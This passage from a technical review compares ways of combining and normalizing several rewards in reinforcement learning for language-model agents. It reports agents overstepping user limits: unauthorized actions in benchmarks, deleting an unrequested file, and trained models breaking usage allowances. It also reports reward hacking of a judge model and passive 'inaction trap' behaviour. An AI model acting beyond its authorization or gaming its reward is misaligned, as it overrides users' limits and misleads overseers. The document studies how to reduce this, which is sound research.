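A developer can keep the comparison between C and D without letting either overtake an attempt that passes. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this for mathematics with a method called HERO. A rule-based verifier sorts the responses to a prompt into correct and incorrect ones, and a reward model then ranks the responses inside each set. Let $m_i$ be the reward-model score of response $i$ after min-max scaling within its own set. The reward is

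$$\hat r_i=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha\,m_i & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta\,m_i & \text{if the verifier accepts it}\end{cases}$$

For problems with easily checked answers, the team sets $\alpha=\beta=0.05$. Rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The verifier keeps priority as long as $\alpha+\beta<1$. If the web-shop developer used the tests as the verifier and the judge as the reward model, joint normalization would give A, B, C and D advantages of +0.90, +1.09, −0.90 and −1.09. C now has a higher advantage than D, but still a far lower one than A.

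Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct solutions, then trained it on 2,000 mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt. They did this separately for three sets of problems. One had answers that a rule could check, another had answers in forms that a rule handles badly, and the last mixed the two. Each cell gives two averages, one for accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and one for accuracy on two benchmarks without them, where GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference.

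| Reward | Easily checked training problems | Hard-to-check training problems | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 48.2 / 47.1 | 48.2 / 47.1 | 48.2 / 47.1 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 55.1 / 54.0 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.1 / 58.9 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every setting. Its largest lead was on hard-to-check questions after training on easily checked ones, where it scored 66.3, against 57.1 for the verifier alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. HERO's gains were smaller on a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, at 2 to 6 points above the better of the two single rewards.

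A plain weighted sum of the same two scores worked much less well. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, accuracy on the easily checked benchmarks was 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9, no real improvement on the verifier alone. On hard-to-check questions, the sums scored between 60.2 and 61.4, compared with 73.2 for HERO. Those figures apparently come from only one of the two benchmarks, HardVerify-Math, where the verifier alone scored 61.0. Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to reward-model scores that make it less clear what counts as a correct answer. The scale of those scores may also have contributed. The team tried cut-offs from 1 to 7 when it used the reward model as a classifier, so raw scores could easily outweigh a 0-or-1 verdict even at a weight of 0.1.

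### Where the verifier is wrong or undecided

HERO's ranking of rejected answers seems to matter more than its ranking of accepted ones. Grading only the rejected answers gave 61.4 on easily checked questions and 68.4 on hard-to-check ones, against 59.4 and 62.2 in a comparison run that apparently graded only the accepted answers. Some rejected answers are correct. On 750 responses to hard-to-check problems, the best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. The reward model with a cut-off of 1 accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. The reward model can therefore lift a wrongly rejected answer above the other rejected ones. But because rejected answers score at most 0.05 and accepted ones at least 0.95, the verifier's decision takes priority even when it is wrong.

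If all responses get the same verdict, the reward model alone decides the ranking, and its influence depends on whether the version of GRPO divides by the group's spread. In a group of eight with four accepted answers and evenly spaced scores, this division puts the best accepted answer 0.2 above the worst. If the verifier accepts all eight, the division raises that difference to about 3.1. The small range set by $\beta$ no longer limits the difference, because $\beta$ cancels, just as a nominal weight does when only one term varies. Min-max scaling has already stretched the scores to fill that range, so even a trivial difference between the best and worst answers is enlarged this much. Without division, the difference stays at 0.1.

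This could be useful for a term that scores the user's intent, because the agent would still learn to respect limits when working on bugs it cannot fix. It depends on a reliable judge, though. Tao and colleagues compared the reward model with the verifier on groups that contained both accepted and rejected responses. In the median group, the reward model scored an accepted response above a rejected one 92% of the time, but in 13.7% of groups its ranking was close to random. When the reward model alone was used for training on hard-to-check problems, its average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to almost zero. The much better results for the reward model in the table presumably come from earlier checkpoints.

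HERO has one more component, a difficulty factor for each prompt:

$$w(\sigma)=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma-\bar\sigma)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward-model scores for that prompt, and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average. The factor multiplies all rewards for the prompt, so prompts with more varied scores should count more. Dividing the rewards by the group's spread would cancel the factor completely. Tao and colleagues report that the factor raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0 on easily checked questions and from 69.4 to 73.2 on hard-to-check ones. If their training included that division, the gain could only be chance. Even without the division, the 3.8-point gain on HardVerify-Math corresponds to only about ten of its 250 problems.

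### Setting an allowed rate of violations

Conditioning and stratified scores set an order between responses, while a constraint limits how often the trained model may break a rule. The web-shop developer could require that at most 1% of attempts edit `payments/`, and train for the best test results within that limit. Such a limit is easier to explain to a user than a penalty weight of 0.5.

The idea predates GRPO. Girgis and colleagues recount that two teams applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023. Moskovitz and colleagues set thresholds on the parts of a composite reward to keep the model from over-optimizing them, and Dai and colleagues maximized helpfulness subject to limits on safety costs.

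The usual method gives each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_k$, which acts as a nominal weight that training adjusts. Let $J_R$ be the expected main reward, $J_{C_k}$ the rate at which the model violates constraint $k$, and $d_k$ the allowed rate. The model maximizes, and the multipliers minimize,

$$\mathcal L=J_R-\sum_k\lambda_k\,(J_{C_k}-d_k)$$

If violations exceed the allowed rate, the multiplier rises and the penalty becomes heavier. If violations are below the rate, the multiplier falls. Girgis and colleagues also make the multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1:

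$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R}+\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training adjusts the numbers $z_k$, and strengthening one constraint reduces the weight on everything else. Each cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so its average is the violation rate.

An allowed rate applies to all prompts together, so an agent that edits `payments/` in 1% of attempts could do so mostly on the few bugs that it can't fix any other way. Small batches also make the feedback noisy. In the gridworld experiment, each update used 64 episodes, so a single violation put the measured rate at 1.6%, above a limit of 1%.

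### How joint normalization couples the multipliers

This feedback works only if changing a multiplier changes the update in the intended way. Theorem 4.1 of *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes what happens under joint normalization. For one group, let $S$ be the weighted sum of the main reward and the costs, $s_S$ its spread, and $g$ the resulting update. Let $N_k$ be the direction that would make violations of constraint $k$ more common. Before taking into account that the multipliers add up to 1, the effect of raising $\lambda_k$ is

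$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\lambda_k}=-\frac{N_k}{s_S}+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,C_k)}{s_S^2}\,g$$

The left-hand part is the intended effect, a stronger push away from violations. The other part arises because the multiplier also changes the shared divisor. Violations usually lower the total, so raising the multiplier increases the spread and shrinks the whole update, including the contributions of the main reward and the other constraints. Theorem 4.1 combines this effect with the competition between multipliers, which must add up to 1. With per-term normalization, only the competition remains, because each term has its own divisor, which no multiplier affects.

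Girgis and colleagues conclude that the shared divisor changes the relative contribution of the other terms, but the formula doesn't support this within one group. The extra part is a multiple of $g$, so it changes the size of the update but not the proportions among the other terms. Those proportions can change over a batch, because each group has its own divisor and a new multiplier rescales some groups more than others.

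When only one cost varies within a group, joint normalization cancels its multiplier, so a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.9. This may be the more damaging problem, and it also affects fixed weights.

### Results for a gridworld, driving and arithmetic

In the gridworld, the allowed rate was 1% each for stepping on lava and for running the battery low. With per-term normalization, violation rates rose towards that limit. With joint normalization, both rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, but the agent reached the goal less reliably across five random seeds. A developer may still prefer the lower violation rates.

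Girgis and colleagues also trained the agent with fixed weights. Under joint normalization, a lava weight of 0.01 cut lava steps almost to the minimum, whereas lava steps fell gradually as the weight rose under per-term normalization. This is consistent with the multiplier cancelling out in groups where only the cost varies.

For the driving experiment, the team trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 11,000 scenes. The overall score multiplies pass-or-fail terms (no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, correct direction, obeying traffic lights) by an average of progress, comfort and similar measures, so a single violation makes the score zero. The constrained runs required 99% compliance on the first three pass-or-fail terms and used the average as the main reward. The "tuned" weights put 80% of the total weight on staying on the drivable area.

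| Training | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score itself | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Equal weights, joint | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal weights, per-term | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
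| Tuned weights, joint | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Tuned weights, per-term | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constraints, joint | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, per-term | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Constraints, PPO | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

All the runs with fixed weights made the car faster and less compliant. With joint normalization, drivable-area compliance fell from 0.789 to 0.643 even when it had 80% of the weight. Constraints reversed this, and for real scenes they mattered more than the kind of normalization. Per-term normalization helped in every comparison, most of all with the tuned weights. The best GRPO model stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of real test scenes, short of the 99% target, and made less progress than before training. The differences between the constrained methods are less certain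 because each row contains a single result.

Training on the overall score is an extreme form of conditioning, since progress and comfort count only if the drive breaks no rule. It increased progress, but it also made collisions more common and lowered the overall score. Girgis and colleagues explain that the multiplication removes the learning signal as soon as one rule is broken. If all 16 sampled drives in a scene break some rule, they all score zero and the scene contributes nothing to training, just as a language model learns nothing from a bug that none of its attempts fixes.

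The last experiment used GSM8K word problems. The main reward was for short answers. The constraints required 99% of answers to have the right format and 99% to be integers. They also required 75%, 90% or 95% to be correct, depending on model size. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% / 297 | 77.0% / 330 | 76.8% / 127 |
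| Constraints, joint | 64.0% / 247 | 75.1% / 335 | 73.1% / 120 |
| Constraints, per-term | 71.2% / 293 | 80.2% / 350 | 88.7% / 257 |
| Constraints, PPO | 60.4% / 347 | 64.2% / 753 | 89.1% / 328 |

For the two smaller models, the constrained per-term method was more accurate than GDPO at about the same length, which is good evidence for it. The 7B result is harder to interpret because the more accurate model also wrote answers twice as long. GDPO with a smaller weight on length might also have produced longer, more accurate answers. All the models met their targets in training but missed them on test problems, so training to an allowed rate does not guarantee that rate on new prompts.

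The choice of main reward also matters. Here correctness is only a minimum requirement, so a model that exceeds it gains nothing by solving more problems. The web-shop developer could likewise make the user's limits the constraint and the tests the main reward, or the reverse.

Girgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which thresholds are achievable. If a threshold can't be met, its multiplier keeps growing and takes weight from every other term, so training can stall. They suggest tightening the thresholds gradually.

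### Training separate policies

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method that trains a separate version of the model for each reward instead of adding the rewards together. It also trains one version on responses that do badly on any of the rewards. All versions share the same parameters except for a short learned prefix, a sequence of trainable vectors that selects the version. Training on the bad responses changes only that version's prefix, so it can't damage the shared model.

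To write a response, PRISM runs all versions in parallel and combines their scores for the next token:

$$z=\sum_k\alpha_k z_k^{+}-\gamma z^{-},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ are the scores from the version trained on reward $k$, and $z^{-}$ are those from the version trained on bad responses. The combined model also generates the responses that every version learns from during training.

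The weights $\alpha_k$ have not disappeared, but the developer can change them after training. Liang and colleagues derive the formula from the ideal solution of an ordinary weighted objective with a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\mu(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_k\alpha_k R_k-\gamma\psi\Big]\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the reference model, $\eta$ sets the strength of the rewards, and $\psi$ is large when any reward is low. In theory, then, the combined model is the one that a weighted sum with the same weights would have produced, apart from $\psi$. The derivation applies to whole responses, and combining scores token by token only approximates it. Any advantage over a weighted sum has to come from how training works in practice, for instance because conflicting rewards no longer cancel within one advantage.

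The team rewarded correctness and format on multiple-choice science questions. Each cell gives the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format, first on ScienceQA and then on the harder GPQA. "Product" multiplies the two rewards.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sum | 54.0% / 6.3% | 76.3% / 21.2% | 83.6% / 27.5% |
| GRPO, product | 55.4% / 9.6% | 74.3% / 11.2% | 84.0% / 24.1% |
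| GDPO | 58.0% / 8.7% | 76.3% / 21.4% | 82.8% / 26.8% |
| PRISM | 68.5% / 28.4% | 76.5% / 25.7% | 84.1% / 28.6% |

PRISM's large lead with the DeepSeek model comes mostly from correct formatting. On GPQA, 81.3% of its answers had the right format, compared with at most 27.7% for the other methods, while its accuracy was only 2 points higher than the best of them. The differences are small for the Qwen models. Liang and colleagues report an overall lead of 8.0 points for the smaller one, but one average in their table doesn't match the figures it is based on. Recalculating that average with the method used for the other rows gives a lead of about 2.6 points.

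The team also trained Qwen2.5-3B to be both helpful and harmless, two goals that often conflict. PRISM scored slightly higher than the other methods on both. On Alpaca prompts, for example, it scored 3.17 for helpfulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for the summed reward.

Changing the weights after training moved the model in the intended direction. On one part of a tool-calling benchmark, Liang and colleagues gave each of three rewards in turn a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Correctness, format and reasoning length were each highest when weighted most heavily. The range of adjustment may be narrow, however. When correctness had the largest weight, 31.5% of the calls were correct, compared with 31.1% in PRISM's main test and 33.2% for GDPO. Memory and computation also grow with the number of versions, so the web-shop agent, with its three terms, would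 need four times as much of both whenever it generates text.

### Strict ordering

A strict ordering lets a lower goal decide only between responses that tie on every higher goal. Conditioning on a 0-or-1 term and HERO's stratified scores both put that term strictly first. A weighted sum can do the same if each weight exceeds everything that the lower terms can contribute together. For the web shop, let $L$ be 1 if the attempt leaves `payments/` alone, $T$ the test result and $J$ the judge score from 0 to 1:

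$$R=4L+2T+J$$

An attempt that edits the folder scores at most 3 in total, and one that leaves it alone scores at least 4. With joint normalization, attempts A to D get −1.38, +1.42, +0.19 and −0.22, so even D, the messy failure, scores higher than A.

Normalizing each term separately can break the priority order. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts edit the folder, and the only attempt that passes the tests is one of those 8. Respecting the ban then raises the advantage by 8.00, while passing the tests raises it by 8.26. If the judge scores are equal, the passing attempt gets a higher advantage than the attempts that respected the ban. To keep the order, the developer has to combine the terms into one reward before normalizing.

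A graded score makes a poor top priority. If the judge gives one attempt 0.81 and another 0.80, the two don't tie, so the tests never count. A threshold solves this by treating all scores above it as equal, but the developer has to choose one that the judge can apply reliably.

A strict ranking of individual attempts also doesn't guarantee that training favors the more obedient agent, because training raises the average reward. Suppose a careful agent never edits the folder and passes the tests 20% of the time, while a reckless one edits it in 5% of attempts and passes 90% of the time. If both get judge scores of 0.5, the formula gives the careful agent an average of 4.9 and the reckless one 6.1. The weight on the ban would have to exceed 28 for the careful agent to average higher.

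Under joint normalization, such a large weight makes the agent learn much less about fixing bugs from any group in which one attempt breaks the rule. In a group of 16 where half pass the tests and nobody edits the folder, passing raises the advantage by about 2. If a single attempt edits the folder and the ban has a weight of 28, the spread of rewards in the group grows so much that passing raises the advantage by only 0.29.

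## When does normalization put finishing the task ahead of the user's instructions?

In a new group of eight attempts at the web-shop bug, the reward has only two terms, the tests and the judge, each with a weight of 1. Four of the eight responses fix the bug, including Response A but not Response B. The judge scores are 0.75 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.787 for three of the others and 0.863 for the remaining three. The spread is 0.5 for the tests and 0.05 for the judge.

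Joint normalization ranks A above B. A's total is 1.75 and B's is 0.90, and this raw lead of 0.85 becomes a lead of 1.7 to 1.9 in the advantage, depending on which of the other six fix the bug. Per-term normalization reverses the order. A leads by 1/0.5 = 2 on the tests, but B leads by 0.15/0.05 = 3 on the judge's score, so B leads by 1.0 overall.

The table gives all eight advantages for one possible division of the other six.

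| Response | Tests | Judge | Joint advantage | Per-term advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 | +0.86 | −0.50 |
| One other | 1 | 0.787 | +0.94 | +0.24 |
| Two others | 1 | 0.863 | +1.09 | +1.76 |
| Two others | 0 | 0.787 | −1.09 | −1.76 |
| One other | 0 | 0.863 | −0.94 | −0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.90 | −0.86 | +0.50 |

Joint normalization makes A more likely and B less likely, and per-term normalization does the opposite. Both methods make the best response, which fixes the bug and scores 0.863, more likely and the worst less likely.

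### Which response would the user want?

The answer depends on why the judge gave A 0.15 points less than B. If A only renamed a few variables that the user wanted left alone, most users would accept that in return for a working shop. But if A rewrote part of the payment code after the user had ruled that out, many users would prefer B, which leaves the shop as it was, with a known bug, to an unrequested change in how customers pay. A judge that averages several criteria can give A 0.75 in both cases.

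A user prefers A if a fixed bug is worth more than 0.15 judge points. Joint normalization with equal weights makes a fixed bug worth 1 judge point. Per-term normalization makes it worth 0.10 in this group, which is the spread of the judge scores divided by the spread of the bug-fix scores. The developer who set both weights to 1 may have intended neither value.

Neither method is neutral between the task and the instructions. Joint normalization depends on the judge's units. If the judge used a scale from 0 to 10 instead, A would get 7.5 and B 9.0, and B would have the higher total by half a point. Per-term normalization is unaffected by that change, but it depends on the other responses the model sampled. If the judge had given three of the other six responses 0.70 and the other three 0.95, its spread would be 0.115 and A would lead B by 0.69. With the original judge scores, A and B would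 be practically tied if A were the only one of the eight to fix the bug.

Per-term normalization divides each term's weight by that term's spread, so switching to it from joint normalization increases the relative influence of the term with the smaller spread. The intent term gains influence if it comes from a judge whose scores bunch together. The task-success term can gain instead if the judge's scores vary widely, or if the intent term is a penalty that about half the group incurs.

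Changing only the shared divisor can't reverse the order of A and B. *CorrGRPO* (2026), for example, keeps the centred total reward but uses a divisor based on the correlations between terms, so that a term with a large scale no longer dominates the divisor. A still ranks ahead of B, as it does under Dr. GRPO and DVAO.

### From one group to a batch

The test and judge terms compete directly only in groups where some responses finish the task and others don't. Suppose a batch has 100 prompts with eight responses each. On 30 prompts every response finishes the task, on 40 half do, and on 30 none do. The judge's scores have a spread of 0.05 on every prompt and are uncorrelated with the test results. Each cell gives the test coefficient and then the judge coefficient, with each term in units of its own spread.

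| Method | All or none finish (60 prompts) | Half finish (40 prompts) | Average over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint normalization | 0 / 1 | 0.995 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.64 |
| Joint, without division | 0 / 0.05 | 0.5 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Per-term, before any batch step | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.40 / 1.00 |

Averaged over the batch, joint normalization gives the intent term more influence than the tests. But nearly all of that influence comes from prompts where every response gets the same test result, so respecting the user's wishes can't turn a pass into a failure. On the 40 prompts where a shortcut could change the test result, the tests count ten times as much as the intent term. A developer who looks only at the average judge score during training could therefore see it rise while the agent learns to overstep the user's limits on those 40 prompts.

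*MemHarness* (2026) trains an agent to retrieve and adapt memories of earlier tasks. The reward is 10 for success plus 0.1 times a format score, which weights three criteria equally: a valid reasoning and action block at each step, one to five memory retrievals per episode, and output only in English. The small coefficient is meant to keep the format score from overshadowing the task, and it does when some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. Assuming advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, as is usual, missing one criterion lowers an attempt's advantage by about 0.007 if half of eight attempts succeed. If all eight fail and only one misses a criterion, its advantage is 3.02 below the others', so the same miss counts about 450 times as much.

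On prompts that no attempt solves, an agent can score well on intent by doing very little, since an attempt that changes nothing breaks no limits. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. When they trained agents with a penalty for bad actions and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero with every random seed. A composite reward also includes a task-success term, but it has no effect when every attempt in a group fails. Whether the agent becomes passive on these prompts depends on how the judge scores an attempt that respects the request but makes no progress on it.

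### When judge noise replaces the user's wishes

The judge's coefficient of 1 in the table is useful only if its scores reflect real differences. Suppose the true differences in a group have a spread of $\tau$ and the judge's random error has a spread of $\nu$. If the error is independent of the true quality, the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}}$$

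If the instruction-following score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the correlation between measured and true scores is 0.93 when the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.45 when they have one of 0.01. Standardizing gives the measured scores the same spread in both cases. In the second case, only about a fifth of the variance that this score adds to the advantage reflects how well the responses follow the user's instructions.

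Joint normalization magnifies noise in the judge's scores when all or none of the responses finish. Per-term normalization also does this in mixed groups, where the noise can override the tests. Suppose all eight responses follow the instructions equally well, half of them finish, and the judge's scores differ only by normally distributed error. With equal weights, about 10% of the 16 pairs of one finished and one unfinished response are then ranked in the wrong order, so one or two are typically reversed. The size of the error makes no difference, because standardizing the scores removes their scale. Joint normalization with an error of 0.02 would almost never reverse a pair.

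Random errors cancel out over many groups and mainly slow training, but a consistent bias does not cancel out. If a judge slightly prefers responses that end with a long summary of the changes, and the responses in a group differ in little else, normalization turns that preference into full-size updates. The model then learns to write these summaries, and the developer sees the intent score rise.

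### Violations too rare to compare

A separate penalty for breaking an explicit limit is less noisy than a judge, but it has an effect only in groups where some responses break the limit and others don't. If each response edits `payments/` with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one such edit is

$$1-0.99^8\approx 7.7\%$$

In the batch of 100 prompts, about eight groups would contain a violation, and only about three of those would be among the 40 mixed groups. Sampling 16 responses per prompt would raise the share of groups with a violation to 14.9%, and raising it to half would take about 69 responses per prompt.

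Violations probably depend on the prompt, though. An average violation rate of 1% could mean that the agent breaks the rule 10% of the time on the tenth of prompts where doing so helps, and never on the rest. Then 57% of the groups for those prompts contain a violation, which is 5.7% of all groups. This is better for training because the comparisons occur on the prompts where the rule matters. But a developer who tests the agent on a small random sample of prompts could miss the problem.

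The choice of normalization matters in mixed groups that contain a violation. Suppose four of eight responses finish the task, one of those four breaks the limit, and the penalty has the same weight as the tests. If we ignore judge scores, joint normalization gives the response that broke the limit the same advantage as one that stayed within it but failed the tests. Per-term normalization gives the response that broke the limit an advantage 1.02 lower than the failed one's, because violations are rarer in the group than failed tests.

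Benchmarks of finished agents suggest that a violation rate of 1% may be too low for some kinds of work. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents acted outside their authorization on 19.2% of the tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office-style tasks and recorded an unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs. Among the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% made one. On the 156 tasks with unambiguous requests, the figure was 4.1%. If violations were independent, a penalty would have an effect in 82% of groups of eight at a violation rate of 19.2%, 73% at 15.2% and 28% at 4.1%. Since *Task Success Is Not Enough* builds traps into its tasks, everyday requests may produce fewer violations.

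*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same behaviour in response to harmless requests. When asked to tidy up, three of four coding agents deleted `.env.old`, a file the user had not told them to remove. These benchmarks test agents after training and don't show how the developers weighted or normalized any reward, so the overreach can't be attributed to normalization. An agent trained on task success alone, with no intent term in its reward, could behave the same way.

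### An instruction-following test that varies only the normalization

Ichihara and colleagues also tested per-term normalization on general instructions, where a reward model's quality score competes with a rule about length. They used requests from the Alpaca dataset, RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model, and equal weights for the two rewards. A response 2.6 times as long as the reference answer gets a length score of 0.42. Each cell gives the reward-model score, then the length score.

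| Training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.55 / 0.42 | 5.26 / 0.42 |
| Joint normalization | 5.81 / 0.36 | 5.56 / 0.37 |
| Joint, without division | 6.24 / 0.34 | 5.90 / 0.34 |
| Per-term normalization | 5.51 / 0.44 | 5.28 / 0.42 |

Unlike the two joint versions, per-term normalization left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome, arguing that a model should stay close to its starting point when two important rewards conflict. But a training run that had no effect would produce the same result. The formula for the spread of per-term advantages suggests how the scores could change so little. If the two rewards had a correlation of −0.8 within groups, the advantages would have a spread of 0.63 instead of 1, and one reward would cancel much of what the other reinforced.

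Despite its name, the experiment measures neither task completion nor adherence to the user's instructions. RM-Mistral-7B rates general quality, which combines how well a response completes a request with how well it follows the details. The length rule is based on an answer that the model never sees, and no user asked for that length. Testing whether a model follows stated limits would require requests such as "use at most 100 words" and a separate check of whether the response complied.

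The translation runs are a slightly closer example of normalization putting the task ahead of the user's instructions, since the request included writing in Japanese and joint normalization led one model not to follow that part. But again, neither reward term directly scored adherence to the request. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights after normalization can be a problem when one objective matters more than another, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

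### Agents rewarded for success and for respecting the user

Several teams have trained agents on both goals and reported the results for each separately. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) uses a method called PPP, which adds three rewards with equal weights. The first is for completing the task. The second adds 0.05 if all the agent's questions are easy for a simulated user to answer, and subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer from the original request and 0.5 for each one that would require real work. The third adds 0.05 if the agent follows the user's preferences about interaction, such as asking questions only at the start, and subtracts a penalty for each breach.

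PPP normalizes the rewards jointly after clipping their total to the range from 0 to 1. This clipping creates priorities that the coefficients don't show.

| Attempt, with a task reward of 1 or 0 | Raw total | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, easy questions, follows preferences | 1.10 | 1 |
| Succeeds, no bonus and no penalty | 1.00 | 1 |
| Succeeds, one burdensome question, follows preferences | 0.55 | 0.55 |
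| Fails, easy questions, follows preferences | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fails, one burdensome question, follows preferences | −0.45 | 0 |

A fully successful attempt gains nothing from the bonuses, and a failed one can't score below zero however much it bothers the user. A success with one burdensome question still ranks well above a failure that doesn't bother the user, but a success with two such questions ranks below it. As printed, the formula clips only the attempt's own total, not the totals used to compute the group mean and spread, though this may just be loose notation.

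The experiment used Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, with groups of eight and vague requests. The table gives the results for one task, in which the agent had to find the functions in a codebase that needed changing. The proactivity column shows the share of sessions with only easy questions, and the preference column shows the share of sessions with at least one question in which the agent followed the user's preferences.

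| Training | Task score (F1) | Proactivity | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Without the question reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Without the preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the task alone made the agent worse at following preferences. Its adherence to a preference for answers in JSON, a structured data format, fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. Adding the two user rewards prevented this but lowered the task score by half a point. On a research task, the agent trained with all three rewards scored 26.6%, compared with 25.5% for the agent trained on the task alone, and followed preferences in 76.9% of sessions, compared with 48.2%.

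The small bonuses may have worked partly because of joint normalization. If all eight attempts fail and one of them earns a bonus of 0.05, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, provided the mean and spread are computed from clipped totals. The paper tests which rewards to include and tries a few coefficients, but it doesn't vary the normalization, so this explanation is a guess.

In one study, 33 programmers rated 100 sessions per model and gave the trained agent 3.75 overall and the untrained one 3.45. The two resolved about the same share of problems (71% and 70%), so the gain in satisfaction probably came from better interaction. Some participants still complained that the questions were too many or too general. The preferences also concern how an agent communicates, and such preferences conflict less with finishing a task than a ban on certain files does.

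### When breaking the limit pays

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies a sharper conflict, in which every task can be completed within the stated limits but breaking a limit earns more task reward than any permitted strategy. In one task, the agent processes jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an external service. The software lets it send more, and the extra requests get more real work done. Shen trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on task reward alone and once with 1 subtracted from the reward for any attempt that broke a limit.

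| Result under a restricted allowance | Untrained | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed the task within the limits | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of possible work done | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

All three models reached the minimum goal in every attempt. The model trained on task reward alone produced more but committed far more violations, and adding the penalty removed most of that extra output. When the user allowed more requests, the model trained with the penalty used them and did 0.965 of the possible work, compared with 0.834 for the untrained model, so the penalty hadn't simply trained it to make few requests regardless of the limit.

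In other workflows, respecting the limits did not reduce the amount of work completed. On 32 new tasks in which a project's owner changed the approval rules midway, both trained models did all the work, but the one trained with the penalty on resource tasks also met the rules in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the one trained without it. The share of training tasks that contained a conflict also affected how often models broke the limit. At the same amount of training on task reward alone, 18.8% of attempts on the request task broke the limit profitably when a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, compared with 81.3% when all of them did. Even with the quarter mix, the figure reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

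Shen shows that the best permitted strategy has a higher reward than the best violation only if the penalty exceeds the extra task reward the violation earns. Joint normalization preserves this ranking in every group because it leaves the raw trade-off between task reward and penalty unchanged, but per-term normalization may not preserve it. In one of Shen's cases, the agent did 0.708 of the work under a tight allowance and all of it under a larger one. Suppose a group contains only permitted attempts with a task reward of 0.708 and violations with a task reward of 1. With a penalty of 1, the totals are 0.708 and 0, so joint normalization favours the permitted attempts. Per-term normalization standardizes the task reward and the penalty separately. Both terms split the group into permitted attempts and violations but favour opposite sides, so at equal weights they cancel and the group produces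 no update.

In the example with A and B, joint normalization put the finished task first and per-term normalization put the instructions first. The reverse happens here because the task reward has the smaller spread, so per-term normalization removes the protection that joint normalization gives the user's limit.

The penalty also has less influence as violations become rarer. If violations are independent, 92% of groups of eight would contain at least one at the untrained model's rate of 27.1%, but only half would at the final rate of 8.3%. Shen also found that adding the penalty after training on task reward alone only partly repaired the damage.

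### Rules that don't compete with the task

When following a rule doesn't reduce task reward, even a small penalty can make an agent break the rule less often. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained two agents with PPO that differed only in a penalty for actions the environment doesn't allow. The penalty was one fortieth of the success reward. After 100 steps, the penalty had lowered repeat violations per episode from 9.87 to 4.65 on one set of tasks and from 10.12 to 5.09 on another. Success also rose. Avoiding impossible actions helps an agent finish, so the penalty and the success reward favored the same behavior. The limits also came from the environment, not from a user.

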